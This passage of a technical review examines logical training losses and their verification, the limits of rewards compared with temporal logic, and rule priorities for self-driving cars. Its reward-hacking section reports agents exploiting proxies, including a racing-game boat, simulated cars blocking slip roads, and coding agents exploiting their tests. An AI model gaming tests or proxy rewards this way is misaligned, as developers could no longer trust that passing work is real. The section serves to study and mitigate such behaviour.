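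Smaller changes are easier to withstand. When Flinkow and colleagues halved the permitted change to 0.1, they could verify 88.2 per cent of the images for QLL, 38.6 per cent for DL2 and 1.4 per cent for the STL-based logic. On Fashion-MNIST, with the full change of 0.2, they could verify 23.2 per cent for QLL and 0 per cent for every other logic.

### Clothes, shoes and dice

Another property for Fashion-MNIST forbids confusing clothing with footwear. If the image shows a coat, the label "coat" must outscore every footwear label under changes of up to 0.1, although it may lose to "pullover". Using QLL, Flinkow and colleagues verified this property for 97.4 per cent of the images with p = 1 and 87.2 per cent with p = 5. DL2 reached 31.0 per cent, and the best version of the STL-based logic reached 28.4 per cent.

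The choice of p does not affect the ranking, because all four settings tested for QLL are far ahead of all four for the STL-based logic. Timeouts can't explain QLL's lead either. The verifier timed out on 36.6 per cent of the DL2 cases, but even if all of these satisfied the property, DL2 would reach only 67.6 per cent. QLL lowered accuracy, from 87.4 per cent correct labels for the baseline to 84.4 per cent at p = 1.

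The dice results are much closer. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network reports which of the six numbers are visible. Opposite faces are never visible together, so one property forbids reporting both. For changes of up to 4/255, the best QLL setting reached 82.9 per cent and the best STL-based setting 82.4 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for the baseline. Two of the fuzzy logics, Gödel and Łukasiewicz, matched the baseline's verification results exactly, which suggests that their logical loss had no effect on training.

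A stricter property requires the network to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. QLL again scored highest, but only 14.7 per cent, compared with 10.6 for the STL-based logic and 6.2 for the baseline. The test set has only 68 images, so QLL's lead over the STL-based logic is about three images, less than the variation between runs. The property combines "and" with "or", and QLL's errors for the two go in opposite directions, but the experiments do not show whether that caused the low score.

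It is also unclear why QLL did better elsewhere. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that both the range of the loss and the smooth approximation of the maximum matter, but could not separate the two effects. Among the fuzzy logics, Gödel's uses the exact minimum, Yager's approximates it and the product logic does neither, yet all of them did similarly badly. In the 2023 comparison, fuzzy logics had even done better than DL2 on a property with "if … then", but that comparison checked only the test images themselves, without attacks or proofs.

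### What a low loss does not guarantee

A theorem about DL2 establishes that its loss is exactly 0 if and only if the formula is satisfied. Capucci and colleagues consider this of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. Their objection is fair for the average loss over a training set, but the DL2 loss on a single image does reach 0 once all the comparisons hold. More importantly, the theorem doesn't explain what a loss of 0.3 means or why lowering it to 0.2 is progress.

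A theorem about the QLL loss gives every value of the loss a logical meaning. At each input, e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the formula can be proved in a version of the logic whose proofs have numerical strengths. The loss of +0.04 from the earlier example corresponds to a degree of about 0.96, where 1 is the threshold for truth. However, the theorem applies to one input at a time, and the logic cannot yet express "for every permitted change to the image".

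A low training loss doesn't show that the network satisfies the property, because the loss describes the worst input that the search found, and a worse one may exist nearby. Flinkow and colleagues say their biggest limitation is that they have no proven bound between the loss and the exact property. They also describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, since the datasets are simple and the networks have only two small convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. Capucci and colleagues call these experiments an independent evaluation of QLL, but Matteo Capucci and Ekaterina Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers.

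A bound would be valuable because verification takes so much computing time. Even for these tiny networks, it took almost nine days in total, compared with less than four for training.

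## Can a reward function express what a logical formula expresses?

The losses in the previous section score a network's output on one input at a time. A car on a long trip makes thousands of decisions that affect each other, and engineers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, with a reward at every step. They could instead state the task as a formula about the whole trip. A common reason for doing so, given in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), is that a task such as patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles is concise in logic, whereas a reward for it is hard to write and may not match the real aim. But most learning algorithms accept only rewards, so engineers have to translate the formula into a reward, and the translation can change the task.

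### Three ways to rank policies

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An objective ranks policies by assigning each one a value J(π), which can be:

- the discounted reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E stands for the expected value, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is below 1
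- the average reward per step in the long run
- the probability that a run satisfies a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL)

LTL is a logic for true-or-false statements about sequences of events. It has STL's operators, such as G ("always") and U ("until"), without their time limits, and adds X ("at the next step").

Suppose an agent can take two routes to a goal. The risky route reaches the goal in 1 step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. The safe route always reaches the goal, but takes n steps.

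| Objective | Risky | Safe, n = 11 | Safe, n = 12 | Safe, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of eventually arriving | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward, 1 per step after arrival | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward of 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.00004 |
| Reward of 1 on arrival, γ = 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.368 |

Under "eventually reach the goal", the safe route is better for every n. Its discounted value is γⁿ⁻¹, which falls below the risky route's 0.9 at n = 12 if γ is 0.99 and at n = 107 if γ is 0.999. Because γⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero, every discount factor below 1 favours the risky route once n is large enough. That preference can be reasonable, because the formula doesn't account for delay and most people would rather have a 90 per cent chance of arriving today than be certain of arriving in a century.

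### Why no discounted reward matches "eventually"

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no translation of "eventually reach the goal" into a discounted reward, however elaborate, always preserves the best policy. Their proof uses an agent that chooses once between two options, here called a door and a waiting room.

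1. Suppose the door leads straight to the goal and the waiting room never does. A correct reward must give the door a higher value, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all further rewards together add at most ε/2.
3. Now let the waiting room lead to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. The agent will eventually arrive with probability 1, but it is almost certainly still waiting at step t, so the discounted value of waiting has hardly changed.
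4. Let the door fail with a small probability. It still has the higher discounted value, although waiting is now the more reliable way to reach the goal.

The proof covers rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, but it assumes that the designer must fix the reward before knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues describe translations that work for any LTL formula once γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on those probabilities. If the environment is known and only the best policy matters, the problem largely disappears. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward.

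### Tasks that need memory

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and some tasks require more than that. Suppose a car drives along road A and then road B and must keep to the same side on both, whether left or right. In LTL this is G left ∨ G right. Let a_L and a_R be the discounted rewards for each side on road A, and b_L and b_R those on road B. The four policies earn:

- acceptable: a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R
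- unacceptable: a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L

Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether the task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They also give an efficient test for known environments. For a set of acceptable policies, the test computes how often each state is visited under each acceptable policy and under every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. A linear program then either finds a reward that separates the two groups or shows that none exists. In small random environments, some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the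 share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

A reward machine adds the missing memory. It has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and bases the reward on both its current state and the latest step. In the two-road example, its state would record which side the car used on road A. The learning algorithm treats the agent's position and the machine's state as a single state, so ordinary methods still apply.

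*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. In LTL, with p for "at the station", this is:

(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p)

No Markov reward with long-run averaging expresses the task of refueling exactly once, because a single visit to the fuel station has no effect on an infinite average. A car that never refuels therefore gets the same average reward as one that refuels once. A reward machine can express the task with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, if it gives a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state.

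Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine works for the task "visit the charger infinitely often" in all environments if its only input is whether the robot is at the charger. A robot that charges once every million steps satisfies the formula, but its average reward can be almost as low as that of a robot that never charges. The robot can then earn more by gambling on a 99 per cent chance of staying at the charger forever than by making rare but certain visits.

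The 2024 paper solves this by building the machine for the environment's particular states and actions. The machine selects a fixed pattern of actions that satisfies the formula if the agent follows it forever. It then gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the pattern, no matter how rarely the pattern passes the charger. With this construction, every LTL formula has a reward machine whose best policies under average reward also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. But if the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine must record every transition seen so far, and the number of its states grows exponentially.

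### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. One is the task with several objectives. A designer might score a car for safety and for speed, and want to maximise the lower of the two scores, or maximise speed only once safety has reached a minimum. Apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward produces either ranking. The only combinations it can express are weighted sums, because the discounted value of any reward is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action:

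J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · visits(s, a)

If a single reward ranks policies only by their safety and speed values, and all three are linear in the visits, the reward must be equivalent to a weighted sum, w₁ · safety + w₂ · speed. The next section describes ways to impose strict priorities and constraints instead.

Markov rewards are also limited in the attitudes to risk they can express. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a 50 per cent chance of 11 to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model caution with a curved function of the total, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve for all runs if γ is at least 0.5. Rescaling the total and adding a constant are the only changes that keep the same preferences between gambles. Intuitively, whether a gamble is acceptable can depend on how much the agent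 has already earned, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, even those that are impossible in a given environment. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, a designer who knows the environment may be able to build a suitable reward.

Some tasks require that something stay possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". The robot need not return, so the reward has to depend on which states allow a return. A designer can list these states for one known environment, but no single reward works in every environment. LTL cannot state this requirement either, because it describes only what happens during a run, not what could have happened.

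### What each formalism cannot rank

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. By this standard, discounted reward machines, average reward and LTL can each express something that the other two cannot.

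Discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, cannot separate zero risk from a tiny risk in the way LTL can. Suppose a policy crashes with probability ε at each step. The probability of never crashing is 1 if ε = 0 and 0 for every positive ε, so under LTL the policy with ε = 0 ranks first and all the others tie. The discounted value changes continuously with ε, so if it is the same for every positive ε, it must have that value at ε = 0 too.

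An LTL formula cannot rank three different arrival times. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, and the formula is either true or false of that run. It therefore assigns at most two different values to three policies that arrive after 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Average reward can't distinguish policies that differ only at the beginning, because rewards from any finite stretch don't affect an infinite average. Both limits are consistent with the 2024 translation, which uses a reward machine and preserves only the best policies, not the whole ranking.

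There are Boolean requirements on a system that none of the three can express. Under the requirement "the probability of a collision is below one in a million", all systems below the limit are equally good. Subramani and colleagues show that scoring individual runs and ranking policies by their expected score cannot produce this ranking. Collision-free runs must score higher for systems below the limit to rank above those over it, but then reducing the risk further still raises the expected score. More general formalisms can express the requirement, though they suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise.

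### Why rewards are easier to learn from

Some learning algorithms for discounted rewards have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which limits how often the algorithm's current policy is far from the best one. The limit depends on the number of states and actions and on the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has this guarantee for the requirement "always stay safe".

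Suppose a robot must choose one of two rooms to stay in. The good room is safe, and in the bad one an accident happens with probability one in a million at each step. After 100,000 trial steps in the bad room, the robot still has a 90 per cent chance of having seen no accident. Under the formula "always stay safe", the good room has value 1 and the bad one 0, because an accident will eventually happen there. With a discounted reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99, the bad room's value is only 0.01 per cent lower, so a wrong choice hardly matters. No fixed number of trial steps is enough to choose reliably under the formula, since the probability of an accident could always be smaller.

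LTL tasks remain learnable in a weaker sense. The algorithm in the 2024 paper translates the formula into an average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, each more accurately than the last. With probability 1, the policies are optimal from some round onwards, but there is no bound on how many rounds this takes.

Discounting the logic itself restores the stronger guarantee for simple goals. If "eventually" has the value γᵗ when the event first occurs at step t, counting from 0, it equals a discounted reward of 1 on arrival. This value is higher for earlier arrivals, but it is also higher for the risky route than for the safe one once n reaches 12. A variant called eventual discounting applies the discount only when the agent receives a positive reward, so waiting does not lower the score and the safe route scores 1 for every n. But for LTL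 formulas in general, eventual discounting preserves the best policy only if the designer chooses γ well, which again requires knowing the transition probabilities.

Deadlines are often a better compromise. Under "Reach the goal within 100 steps", the safe route is better if n is at most 100 and the risky route is better otherwise, and 100 steps are enough to tell whether a run met the requirement. Alur and colleagues cite a concurrent proof that rules out PAC guarantees for all LTL objectives without such a fixed horizon. Deadlines also make STL usable in training, since a program can compute the satisfaction degree at the end of each run and use it as a reward. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) belongs to this line of work.

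### A formal definition of reward hacking

Designers often train on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. Reward hacking means that the agent raises the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race, and coding agents that exploit their tests are a more recent example. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

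J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The two routes are hackable in this sense if the true objective is the probability of arriving and the proxy is the reward with γ = 0.99. At n = 12, switching from the safe route to the risky one raises the proxy from 0.895 to 0.9 but lowers the probability of arriving from 1 to 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how a simplified reward can go wrong. The true reward is 1 for each clean room among the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower. This makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no set of cleaned rooms scores higher on the proxy than another set with a higher true reward.

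The second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic with probability 0.9.

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, and attic with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy favours the policy with the lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if all random policies are allowed, a pair of Markov rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value under each reward is linear in its visit counts, and the visit counts of random policies fill a region with volume. On such a region, two non-constant linear functions either rank all points the same way or order some pair oppositely. The result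 still holds if only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered, because these also fill a region with volume. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same value.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if training would never find the policies involved or the loss is negligible. Hackability therefore shows only that optimising the proxy could do harm.

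### Optimising a proxy within limits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, encounters. It is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate in normal traffic. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic moved freely, and the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

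Human drivers hardly ever block a slip road, which suggests penalising behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The gains in proxy and true reward are each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation is r, and χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward has risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

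Developers of language models already penalise distance from an initial model, but they measure it by comparing the probabilities of actions, which can miss harm that builds up over long runs. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, small reductions in each insulin dose added up to dangerous blood sugar levels. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the penalty is based on visits.

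| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks, but in the pandemic simulation it recovered little of the possible improvement. These results also use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each task. A designer who has only the proxy cannot choose the strength this way or measure r.

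Repairing the proxy reward is an alternative to limiting the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This guarantees a policy at least as good as the base policy, but that policy may still be far from the best one.

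## How can strict rules and trade-offs be combined in one specification?

In Austin, Texas, a scooter rider fell out of a bike lane into the path of a driverless Waymo car. The car swerved left, almost into the oncoming lane, and missed the rider. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident as an example of conflicting rules, because the car could not obey both "never hit anyone" and "stay in your lane".

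If a car cannot both stay in its lane and keep the required distance from a rider, a specification that joins these two rules with "and" is false whatever the car does, so it gives no reason to prefer avoiding the rider. The satisfaction degree ranks the options, but it gives the same score to being a metre over the lane line and being a metre too close to the rider.

Violations are also too common for a single pass-or-fail verdict to be useful. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) scored 576 simulated drives against 14 driving rules. Only about 4 per cent violated no rule, and the average drive violated four. The researchers had chosen scenarios that force trade-offs, so ordinary drives would probably violate fewer rules.

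Suppose a car has three options when a rider falls in front of it and there is no oncoming traffic:

| | Brake in lane | Swerve | Wide swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on hitting the rider (m/s) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall from 1 m of clearance (m) | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Distance over the lane line (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Discomfort (0 to 10) | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Most people would probably choose the ordinary swerve. Whether a specification agrees depends on how it combines the four rows.

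### Weighted sums

A weighted sum assigns a penalty to every violation. Suppose the penalties are 10 points per metre per second of impact speed, 10 per metre of missing clearance, 4 per metre over the line, and w per unit of discomfort. The totals are 30 + 2w for braking in lane, 2.5 + 4w for the swerve and 10 + 9w for the wide swerve. With w = 1, the swerve has the lowest total. Once w exceeds 13.75, braking in lane has the lowest total, so the car hits the rider to reduce discomfort.

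Small penalties can also add up over time. Under the cost function from the first section, with one point per second of delay and a thousand per violation, a car stuck behind an obstacle for more than 17 minutes would get a lower total by violating the distance rule than by waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that, for this reason, a driving agent may crash into an obstacle instead of waiting.

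In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found the problem in published work. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed the higher total reward.

They also calculated how much risk each function accepts. A car that maximises expected reward sets off if

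p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash) > G(parked)

where p is the probability of arriving and G the total reward. With 100 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, the car drives whenever p is above one third. To keep it parked when more than one trip in 100,000 would end in a crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes as that. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real-world standards don't apply.

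One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that a driving policy early in training crashes so often that a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) instead puts all objectives on the same scale and gives larger weights to those higher in a hierarchy. This makes the weights easier to choose, but many small gains on a long trip can still outweigh one serious loss.

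Weights can reproduce strict priorities if each rule is either satisfied or violated. Chang and colleagues give a rule the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. Four rules in strict order then have the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating the top rule outweighs violating the other three together. No finite weights can guarantee this when violations come in degrees, because the difference on the top rule can be arbitrarily small, and differences on lower rules can then outweigh it.

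### Hard constraints and shields

Another approach makes some rules compulsory and optimises an objective among the options that satisfy them. If the car must avoid the rider, keep a full metre of clearance and stay in its lane, no option in the table qualifies, so the specification gives no answer. Without the lane rule, only the wide swerve qualifies. If avoiding the rider is the only compulsory rule, the ordinary swerve is chosen because it is the most comfortable option that qualifies. But if the rider falls so close that every option ends in a collision, no option qualifies, and the rule does not distinguish an impact at 2 metres per second from one at 15.

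Constrained reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximise its expected reward while keeping the expected harm within a limit. Suppose a fast route takes 10 minutes with a two-in-a-million chance of a collision, a slow route takes 20 minutes with no risk, and the limit is one in a million. The best policy picks each route with equal probability and averages 15 minutes. It meets the limit on average, although half of its trips use a route that exceeds it.

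A run-time shield enforces constraints while the system operates. It checks each action that a controller proposes, which may itself be a neural network, and replaces any action that would lead to a violation. A control barrier function supplies a suitable test. For the braking rule, let b be the distance to the pedestrian minus 5 metres, and require

rate of change of b ≥ −α · b

With α = 0.5 per second, a car 25 metres away may approach at up to 10 metres per second, and a car 7 metres away at up to 1. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance falls to 5 metres, so a car that obeys the condition never comes closer than that. Drivers control speed only through acceleration, so *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that applies a second condition of the same kind to this limit on approach speed. At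 each step, the paper's program searches for control inputs that satisfy all the conditions and minimise an objective function.

A shield can slow a car only as quickly as the brakes allow. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, the permitted speed is 2.5 metres per second, and no braking force can achieve that at once. The guarantee also depends on perception, because a shield cannot keep the car away from a pedestrian the network has failed to detect.

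When no solution satisfies all the conditions, Xiao and colleagues relax rules in order of priority. With three groups of rules, the program first tries to satisfy them all. It then relaxes the lowest group alone, then the middle group alone, then both, and relaxes the top group only if these attempts all fail. Each additional group doubles the number of possible attempts. The program may violate a relaxed rule, but the violation adds a weighted penalty to the objective. The method therefore uses constraints to enforce the rules it keeps, priorities to decide which rules to relax, and weights to limit how far it violates them.

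### Strict priorities

A strict priority order is called lexicographic because it compares options the way a dictionary orders words. A lower rule counts only if all higher rules are tied. If the rows of the table are in order of priority, the wide swerve wins because it has 5 centimetres more clearance, even though it involves 2 more metres in the oncoming lane.

People can disagree with the choices that a strict ranking of rules produces. In one comparison by Helou and colleagues, the first drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The researchers ranked being on the wrong side as the worse violation, but all 14 annotators preferred the second drive.

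Risk makes the problem more serious. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises "safety first" as the principle that any added chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. If driving always carries some risk and staying parked carries none, a car that follows this principle will stay parked.

They also show that no single reward can express the principle. As with the discounted rewards in the previous section, the expected value changes gradually with the probability of a crash, whereas "safety first" requires an abrupt change once that probability exceeds zero. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that representing such preferences requires a list of numbers for each outcome, compared from first to last.

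An agent can learn from such a list. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that look for a policy that maximises one reward and, among all policies that do so, maximises the next. The paper proves that these algorithms converge. Learning can be harder in practice, and Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that some earlier methods could fail to reach the goal.

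The usual repair is a threshold below which a violation doesn't count. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each violation score with

max( risk − γ, 0 )

where γ is the tolerated risk for that rule. If the car may miss its clearance by 10 centimetres, the two swerves tie on clearance, and the ordinary one wins because it stays closer to its lane. Thresholds also let the car leave the garage. But a shortfall of 11 centimetres would still outweigh any distance over the lane line, so the threshold itself needs careful justification.

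"Risk" here is a single number that summarises the possible outcomes, and its value depends on how they are summarised. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to no impact in 95 of 100 equally likely situations and to an impact at 10 metres per second in the other five. The average impact speed is 0.5 metres per second, the worst is 10, and the average over the worst tenth of situations is 5. "Value at risk" at 90 per cent is the lowest speed that the impact does not exceed in at least 90 of the 100 situations. Here it is 0, so a designer who uses it would call the manoeuvre safe.

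### Rulebooks

A rulebook lets people set strict priorities where they are sure of them and leave other questions open. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that gives each outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with a preorder, so one rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or their order may be undefined.

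The order on the rules determines an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less than y does.

Suppose the collision rule is at the top, comfort is at the bottom, and clearance and lane keeping lie between them with no order between the two. The swerve is better than braking in lane because it does better on the collision rule, which outranks lane keeping and comfort, where it does worse. The two swerves are incomparable because one does worse on clearance, the other does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on the collision rule, the only rule ranked above these.

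When the rulebook cannot compare outcomes, the developer chooses between them. Unlike a hard constraint that gives an undefined answer, the rulebook still excludes the collision. No situation is infeasible, because the rulebook ranks the outcomes it can compare even when all of them are terrible. This requires scores that show how bad a violation is. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring speeding by how long the car exceeds the limit, and advise against simply scoring it as 1. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies as the score.

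Engineers can refine a rulebook in three ways:

- add a priority between two rules that had none
- merge rules of equal rank into one score, for instance a weighted sum
- add a new rule below all the others

Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an existing strict preference. Inserting a new rule higher up can.

The weights in a weighted sum add information about trade-offs that a ranking of rules does not contain. Under the definition above, if all rules have equal rank, one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on every rule and better on at least one. Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) therefore simplify slightly when they describe weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

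### Nineteen traffic rules

Chang and colleagues turned 19 driving objectives from earlier work into code. Fourteen have an STL formula and a violation score, and the other five have only a quantity to minimise. Some examples, in words:

| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists | the car's outline never overlaps theirs | kinetic energy the car loses plus kinetic energy they gain |
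| Stay in the drivable area | the whole outline is always inside it | highest value of the area outside plus the squared distance from the drivable area |
| Front clearance | the distance always exceeds a threshold | largest shortfall |
| Lane centring | none | sum of the distances from the centre line |

The drivable-area score includes a distance term because the car's area outside the road stops growing once the whole car has left it. Without that term, a car just beyond the kerb would score the same as one far into a field.

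Nineteen rules have more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders. Chang and colleagues make the choice manageable by sorting the rules into seven groups and letting users rank the groups. The default order puts safety-critical rules at the top, followed by rules about road structure, such as staying on the correct side. Progress and comfort come last.

They compared the result with human judgements that Helou and colleagues had collected. Sixty-five experienced drivers had watched pairs of simulated drives through 92 scenarios and chosen the more reasonable drive in each pair, giving 1,682 comparisons. A statistical model combined their votes into one verdict per pair. The tests left out progress and comfort because the data did not suit them.

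| Method | Agreement with the combined verdict |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with a decision tree for incomparable pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| ScenicRules rulebook | 80.9% |
| ScenicRules rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The random forest, a machine-learning model in which many decision trees vote, had to be trained on the annotators' choices, which the untuned ScenicRules rulebook did not use. The models' scores vary by about two or three percentage points between test runs, so their ranking is uncertain.

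Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. This explains only part of it, because a good model can predict the majority view better than a typical individual does. Helou and colleagues found that on the easy pairs, where more than nine in ten annotators agreed, the random forest matched them 93.3 per cent of the time, while the older rulebook with its decision tree matched them only 86.8 per cent of the time.

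Overall agreement also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. In one pair, one drive hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher, whereas 29 of 34 annotators preferred the other drive. Helou and colleagues' rulebook cannot produce this error, because its top rule forbids hitting people.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. By default, the whole outline of the car must stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required this only of the car's centre, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons and the deciding rule changed in 171. Agreement with people fell from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent. Defining "front", "left" and "right" by the car's heading instead of its future path changed only 23 preferences but 251 deciding rules. Two versions of a rulebook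 can therefore select nearly the same drives on the basis of different rules, which matters if an investigator later asks why a car acted as it did.

### Who sets the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They would leave the other priorities to manufacturers. nuTonomy's system used about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

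In one simulation, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one driving against the traffic in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, and it cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to slow down. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there. Under the second rulebook, the car avoids blame but hits at a higher speed, and the people in the other vehicles might reasonably want a say in that choice.

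A fixed order may not suit every situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty could rank progress above the rules about road structure, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. When they kept the safety-critical group at the top and chose the best order of the other groups for each scenario, agreement with people rose to 86.0 per cent. But each scenario has only about 18 comparisons, and they appear to have used the same comparisons to choose the order and to score it, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

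In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook ranks clearance above predictable driving, so it favors a sudden lane change. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. The search for a better rule order solved this by ranking predictability higher in that scenario. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules could instead distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause. This seems better, because a higher rank for predictability would also apply when the car itself drives too close to someone, whereas a revised clearance rule would change the verdict only when the pedestrians approach the car.

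## Can the requirement be placed on the whole system instead?

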